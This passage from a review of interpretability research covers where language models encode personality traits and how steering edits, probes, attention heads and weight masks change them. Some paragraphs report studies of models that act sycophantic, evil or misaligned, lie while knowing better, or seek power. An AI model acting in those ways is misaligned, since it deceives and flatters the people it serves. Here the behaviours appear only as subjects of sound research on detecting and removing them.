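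### A matched test for personality

A fair comparison would start from one set of contrastive texts, compute s in the same feed-forward layers, and test four edits:

- the full vector s;
- s with the chosen mask;
- the remainder that the mask leaves out;
- s with random masks that keep the same number of neurons in each layer.

One or two random masks are too few for the comparison. With 19, a chosen mask that was no better than random would beat them all only once in 20 tries. The random edits also need more strength, because the neurons they keep have smaller differences. If the differences are normally distributed, a random mask needs about three times the strength to produce a change of the same length in the neurons.

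The main comparison should be at equal trait scores, since a user wants a certain amount of extraversion with the fewest side effects. A useful second comparison would match the length of the vector added to the residual stream.

Researchers should also measure each edit's side effects at a range of strengths, from zero to the point where the text breaks down, because a comparison at a single strength can favor the wrong edit. Suppose a sparse edit scores 8 for the trait and loses 3 points on mathematics, while a dense edit scores 9 and loses 6. If the dense edit at a lower strength scores 8 and loses only 2 points, it is the better choice for that amount of the trait. The measurements should cover mathematics, fluency, the other four traits and word probabilities on unrelated text. Researchers should choose the strengths using separate questions from those used for the final scores, as Wu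 and colleagues did.

Any optimisation has to apply to both the sparse and the dense intervention. If a sparse method trains the strength of every neuron, as DSI does, the dense vector should get the same training on the same texts.

Each existing study meets some of these conditions. AUSteer and the methods it is compared with use the same contrastive pairs, but they edit different parts of the model in different ways. DSI and function vectors differ in how they are fitted and which layers they use. Cheng and colleagues come closest in form, comparing a dense vector with shortened versions of itself, but they test only refusals. For personality, the closest is DPN-LE, which compares editing 0.5% and 3% of neurons but tests nothing near the full vector.

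## Evidence on location from layers, attention heads and subnetworks

Besides feed-forward neurons, researchers have looked for traits in whole layers, attention heads and individual weights. Their studies identify different layers, mostly because they measure different things at different tokens. The best evidence that traits depend on a small part of the model comes from attention heads. In one model, switching off a few heads sharply weakened a prompted persona without affecting general knowledge. But the most important heads were the same for every persona tested, so they seem to carry style in general rather than any one trait.

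### Distances between personas in each layer

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025) looked for the layers that best separate statements that fit a persona from statements that don't. It used 14 personas, covering five ethical theories, four political positions and the high end of each Big Five trait. A language model wrote 300 fitting and 300 non-fitting statements for each persona. For example, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" fits extraversion.

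They ran the statements through Llama-3-8B, Granite-7B and Mistral-7B and recorded the residual stream at the last token. After reducing the activations to a few principal components, they measured how far apart the two groups were. The distance was largest in layers 20 to 31 of 32. For extraversion in Llama-3-8B, it grew from 0.38 in layer 1 to 27.47 in layer 31.

Much of that growth probably comes from the vectors in the stream getting longer as each layer adds to them. The *silhouette score* compares distances within and between groups and does not depend on scale, with 1 meaning perfect separation. It rose only from 0.58 to 0.79. The groups were therefore already fairly distinct in layer 1, perhaps because of their vocabulary.

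Cintas and colleagues then searched the last layer of Llama 3 for the residual stream coordinates that best identify each persona. For each statement and coordinate, they computed the share of statements not fitting the persona that had a higher value. They then used an algorithm to search for the set of statements and coordinates where these shares were most unusual. All five traits shared 312 of the 4,096 coordinates, and each trait had between 62 and 209 of its own.

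These coordinates separated high from low statements well, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.89 for extraversion. A separate search for coordinates that distinguish each trait's statements from those of the other four worked well only for neuroticism, where precision was 0.90, compared with 0.42 to 0.57 for the other traits. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits whose high end is socially undesirable, so the last layer may reflect how attractive a description is more clearly than which trait it concerns. The coordinates unique to each trait are also weak evidence that the traits have separate locations, because the stream's coordinates are arbitrary.

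### Probing and editing every layer

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, told 11 models to answer questions as a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable person. In each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify which of the three instructions the model had received. They report *V-information*, the amount by which the activations reduce the probe's uncertainty about the answer. With three equally common labels, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.099, in the units that the published figures appear to use. These are the averages for LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct:

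| Layers | V-information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.417 | 38% |
| 4–7 | 0.881 | 80% |
| 8–11 | 1.044 | 95% |
| 12–15 | 1.098 | 100% |
| 16–31 | 1.099–1.100 | 100% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers. But most of the information is available by layers 4 to 7, and Ju and colleagues' probe can't improve after layer 12 because it is already at the maximum. Harada and Hamada contrast this study with their own finding that traits become readable early. The two results are close, though, since Harada and Hamada's probe became accurate around layer 6.

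The probe may also be detecting an instruction rather than a personality. The paper describes the probed token as the final output token in one place and the final input token in another. If it is the final input token, the model hasn't answered yet, so the probe could only detect how the model has processed the instruction.

Ju and colleagues also used the probes for steering. At every layer and for each new token, the method checks whether the probe already predicts the target trait. If not, it adds

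Δ = (logit(p) − b − w · r) w / ‖w‖²

where r is the residual stream, w and b are the probe's weights and bias for the target, and logit(p) is the score that corresponds to a chosen probability p. This is the smallest change that gives the target that score. Take w = (3, 4), b = 0, r = (1, −1) and p = 0.9. The score has to rise from −1 to about 2.20, so the edit adds about (0.38, 0.51). The method is therefore a form of dense steering whose strength adapts to each token.

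In the main test, the prompt asked for one trait and the edit aimed at another. In the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B, a classifier found the target trait in 44% of answers on average, compared with 33% and 30% for two earlier editing methods. The success rate depended heavily on the pair of traits and was 49% from agreeableness to neuroticism but only 3% in the opposite direction. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.6 points on MMLU, and answers took about three times as long. Because the method edits all layers together, the results don't show which layer matters most.

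### Attention heads chosen by a probe

PAS (Personality Activation Search) steers attention heads instead of whole layers. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, designed it to make a model fill in a questionnaire as a particular person would. They had answers from 307,313 people to a 120-statement questionnaire and a 300-statement one, and tested the method on 300 representative people. PAS has three steps:

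1. Write statements from the person's shorter questionnaire as questions followed by "Yes" or "No", and run them through the model.
2. Train a probe on the output of every attention head to separate the two kinds of text, and keep the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out examples.
3. Push the output of each selected head along its probe's direction, and search for the strength that best reproduces the person's answers.

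PAS beat DPN-LE on total error over the five traits, a score where lower is better. In Llama-3-8B, PAS scored 4.41, while a personality description in the prompt scored 7.03.

Steering 24 of the model's 1,024 heads worked best. The score was 4.53 with 6 heads, 4.47 with 12 and 4.82 with 48. Zhu and colleagues conclude that personality information is concentrated in a small group of heads. But the differences are small, and going from 24 to 48 heads worsened the score by only about 0.08 points per trait. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would show how much the selection matters.

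PAS works much less well on free text, as its low PersonalityBench average showed. One possible reason is that the two kinds of text used to train the probes end in different words, so a head can score well just by distinguishing "Yes" from "No". Such a head could help the model answer questionnaires but have little influence on how it writes.

### Three heads for six personas

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found a smaller group of heads with a clear effect on free text. They studied six personas, none of them a Big Five trait: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). For each, they computed mean-difference vectors in the residual stream and in the output of every attention and feed-forward block.

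In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona direction in the residual stream changed abruptly after the attention block of layer 20 and then stayed almost constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at layer 14. Izawa and colleagues scored each head in that block by the dot product of its contribution with the whole block's persona vector. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. If these heads carry every persona, the personas must differ in the direction of the heads' output.

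They compared steering at several sites by the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For humour in Qwen, steering the heads scored 60.7, compared with 28.9 for steering the whole attention output and 17.8 for steering the stream after the feed-forward block. Steering only part of an attention block's output can therefore work better than steering all of it. The experiment is nearly a matched test of a mask, but it doesn't include random sets of three heads as a control.

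The study also shows that MMLU is a poor test of whether steering has damaged a model's writing. For five of the six personas, MMLU scores changed by no more than about half a point, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent. The small MMLU losses reported for other dense methods therefore don't show that the text stayed readable.

The heads may be less concentrated in other models. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are larger and have different architectures, had such heads in several layers.

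### Why studies point to different layers

Studies of models of about the same size have placed personality in early, middle and late layers. Two studies not in the table also point to the middle layers. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) found the largest differences between personalities in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, and *The Geometry of Persona* (2025) found that steering worked best in layers 14 to 16.

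| Study | What it measured | Token | Model | Where it was highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Hamada | Probe accuracy for the trait a statement concerns | Last prompt token | Llama-3-8B | From about layer 6 onwards |
| Harada and Hamada | Number of selective neurons | Last prompt token | Llama-3-8B | Layers 6–11 and 16–19 |
| Ju and colleagues | Probe information about the instructed trait | Final input or output token | LLaMA 3.1 8B | From layers 12–15 onwards |
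| Zheng and colleagues | Separation of high and low prompts | Last prompt token | Llama-3-8B | Visible from layer 12, clearer with depth |
| Cintas and colleagues | Distance between fitting and non-fitting statements | Last statement token | Llama-3-8B | Layer 31 |
| Deng and colleagues | Number of selected neurons | Generated tokens | LLaMA-3-8B | Deeper layers |
| Deng and colleagues | Effect of editing a few layers | Generated tokens | LLaMA-3-8B | Middle layers |
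| Wei and colleagues | Number of selected neurons, by topic | Generated tokens | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B | Mainly middle layers |
| Izawa and colleagues | Effect of steering one block's output | Response tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention block of layer 14 |

A model can recognise a trait in early layers and express it only in later ones because the two happen at different tokens. Suppose the prompt describes a cheerful, talkative person. Early layers can already encode the meaning of the description at its own tokens. The first word of the answer may be "I", which has nothing to do with extraversion, so its activations can reflect the description only after an attention block has copied information from the earlier tokens. A probe might therefore detect the trait at layer 6 on the description but only at layer 14 on the answer.

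Experiments on personas support this order. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain swapped activations between runs to see which components mattered. They found that early feed-forward layers turn the persona's tokens into richer representations, which attention blocks in the middle layers then use to shape the output. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* describes a similar sequence in role-play, in which the model picks up cues about the character, combines them into a stable intention and then expresses it in words.

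The results also depend on the measure used. Harada and Hamada found that the five traits formed less distinct clusters in deeper layers, even though a probe could still separate them. This can happen because a probe needs only a few directions that separate the traits, while clusters also spread out when statements differ in other ways.

NPTI's results showed that the layer with the most selected neurons isn't necessarily the best one to edit, because later layers respond more strongly to some edits than to others. Suppose a middle layer has 100 selected neurons and editing each raises the trait score by 0.02, while a late layer has 400 and editing each raises it by 0.002. If the effects simply add up, editing all the selected neurons raises the score by 2 points in the middle layer and 0.8 in the late one.

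Izawa and colleagues found this kind of gap. The persona direction remained in the residual stream in all later layers, but steering the output of later blocks had little effect. They multiplied each block's own vector by the same factor, so the comparison somewhat favours blocks with large persona differences, whose longer vectors gave stronger pushes.

Even for one model and one measure, a trait's location may depend on the role the model is playing, so a location found with the default assistant persona may not hold for other characters. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors under different prompted personas and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different representation in each.

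### Subnetworks made by removing weights

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for personas in a model's weights. They mostly used Myers–Briggs, a popular scheme that sorts people into 16 types using four either-or letters, such as I for introverted or E for extraverted.

Their basic method runs example texts for one persona through the model and scores each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the average absolute value of its input. A weight of 0.5 with an average input of 2 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.9 with an average input of 0.5 scores 0.45. For each output of a layer, the method keeps the highest-scoring weights and sets the rest to zero. In the main Myers–Briggs experiment, it kept 40% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-2-13B.

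With the better of two scoring rules, this produced the intended personality type 75% of the time, which apparently means 12 of the 16 types. With the other rule, the rate was 44% when the model kept 40% of its weights and 69% when it kept 60%.

The subnetworks for opposite types are almost identical. On average, the masks for introverted and extraverted types differed in 1.34% of their entries, and those for the other three pairs of letters in 0.75% to 1.08%. Two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights would differ in 48%. Most of the weights each mask keeps are therefore probably needed for language in general. But 1.34% of a 13-billion-parameter model is well over 100 million weights, so the small percentage doesn't mean that the difference is confined to a few places.

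The masks did better than prompts but worse than fine-tuning. On questions about seeking power, LLaMA-2-13B scored 41.0% with a prompt, 45.5% with retrieved examples, 56.5% with the best mask and 64.0% after fine-tuning. The paper describes this task as binary, so guessing would score 50%, and the best mask was only modestly better than that. In a role-playing test, two different models have identical prompting scores on all five sets of questions. This is probably a copying error, and it makes the reported gains on this test unreliable. Ye and colleagues did not compare the masks with steering vectors.

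Their evidence that the masks preserve general ability is also weak. Masking lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy only from 37.8% to 36.2%, but the unmasked score was already low. Ju and colleagues measured 63.5% for the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B, a closely related model. Because the unmasked score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, there is little room to detect damage.

Ye and colleagues tested which parts of the mask matter by restoring the removed weights one matrix at a time. Llama-3-8B normally answers as an ENFJ, and the mask had made it an INFP. Restoring one feed-forward matrix in layer 3 changed the balance between P and J from 15–4 to 6–13, back towards the original J. Restoring an attention matrix in layer 0 changed little. They conclude that the feed-forward weights are causally necessary for the INFP persona.

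The experiment shows only that the persona depends on the absence of the restored weights. Some of the change looks like general disturbance. ENFJ and INFP share the letter F, so a return to the original type should have left F high, but F fell from 17 to 11 and its opposite, T, rose from 3 to 9.

### Tests that remove components

Izawa and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a persona needs particular components. They used a system prompt to induce each persona in Qwen2.5-7B, then zeroed the output of the highest-scoring heads, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, but not when they zeroed random heads or high-scoring heads in layers where steering had little effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, and instruction following did not decline when they zeroed the heads in layer 20.

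This makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But the persona came from the system prompt, and attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the heads may be needed only to carry the persona description into the answer. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned to have the persona would show whether the heads are also needed when the persona comes from training.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model, but removed a dense direction rather than attention heads. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered broad misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing random directions, matched for their effect on coherence, left it near 22%. The direction therefore accounts for about half of the behaviour, and the rest must come from something else in the model.

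The closest evidence on neurons concerns emotion. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set the highest-ranked neurons in every layer to zero and measured how far the residual stream still pointed along an emotion direction. Removing two to four neurons per layer reduced this signal sharply, but removing more, up to 128, reduced it little further. A few neurons evidently contribute much more than the rest. But the experiment measured an internal signal, so the text might still have sounded emotional.

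Removing a component can also fail to show that it matters. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studied attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying. In Mistral-7B, replacing these heads' outputs with average values disrupted the behaviour. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, doing this to 57 of the 5,120 heads had no more effect than doing it to random heads. However, restoring the 57 heads' normal outputs in a disrupted run brought the behaviour back. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways in large models that can take over. If personality traits also have redundant pathways, removing a set of "extraversion neurons" from a large model might change nothing, even if the model normally uses them.
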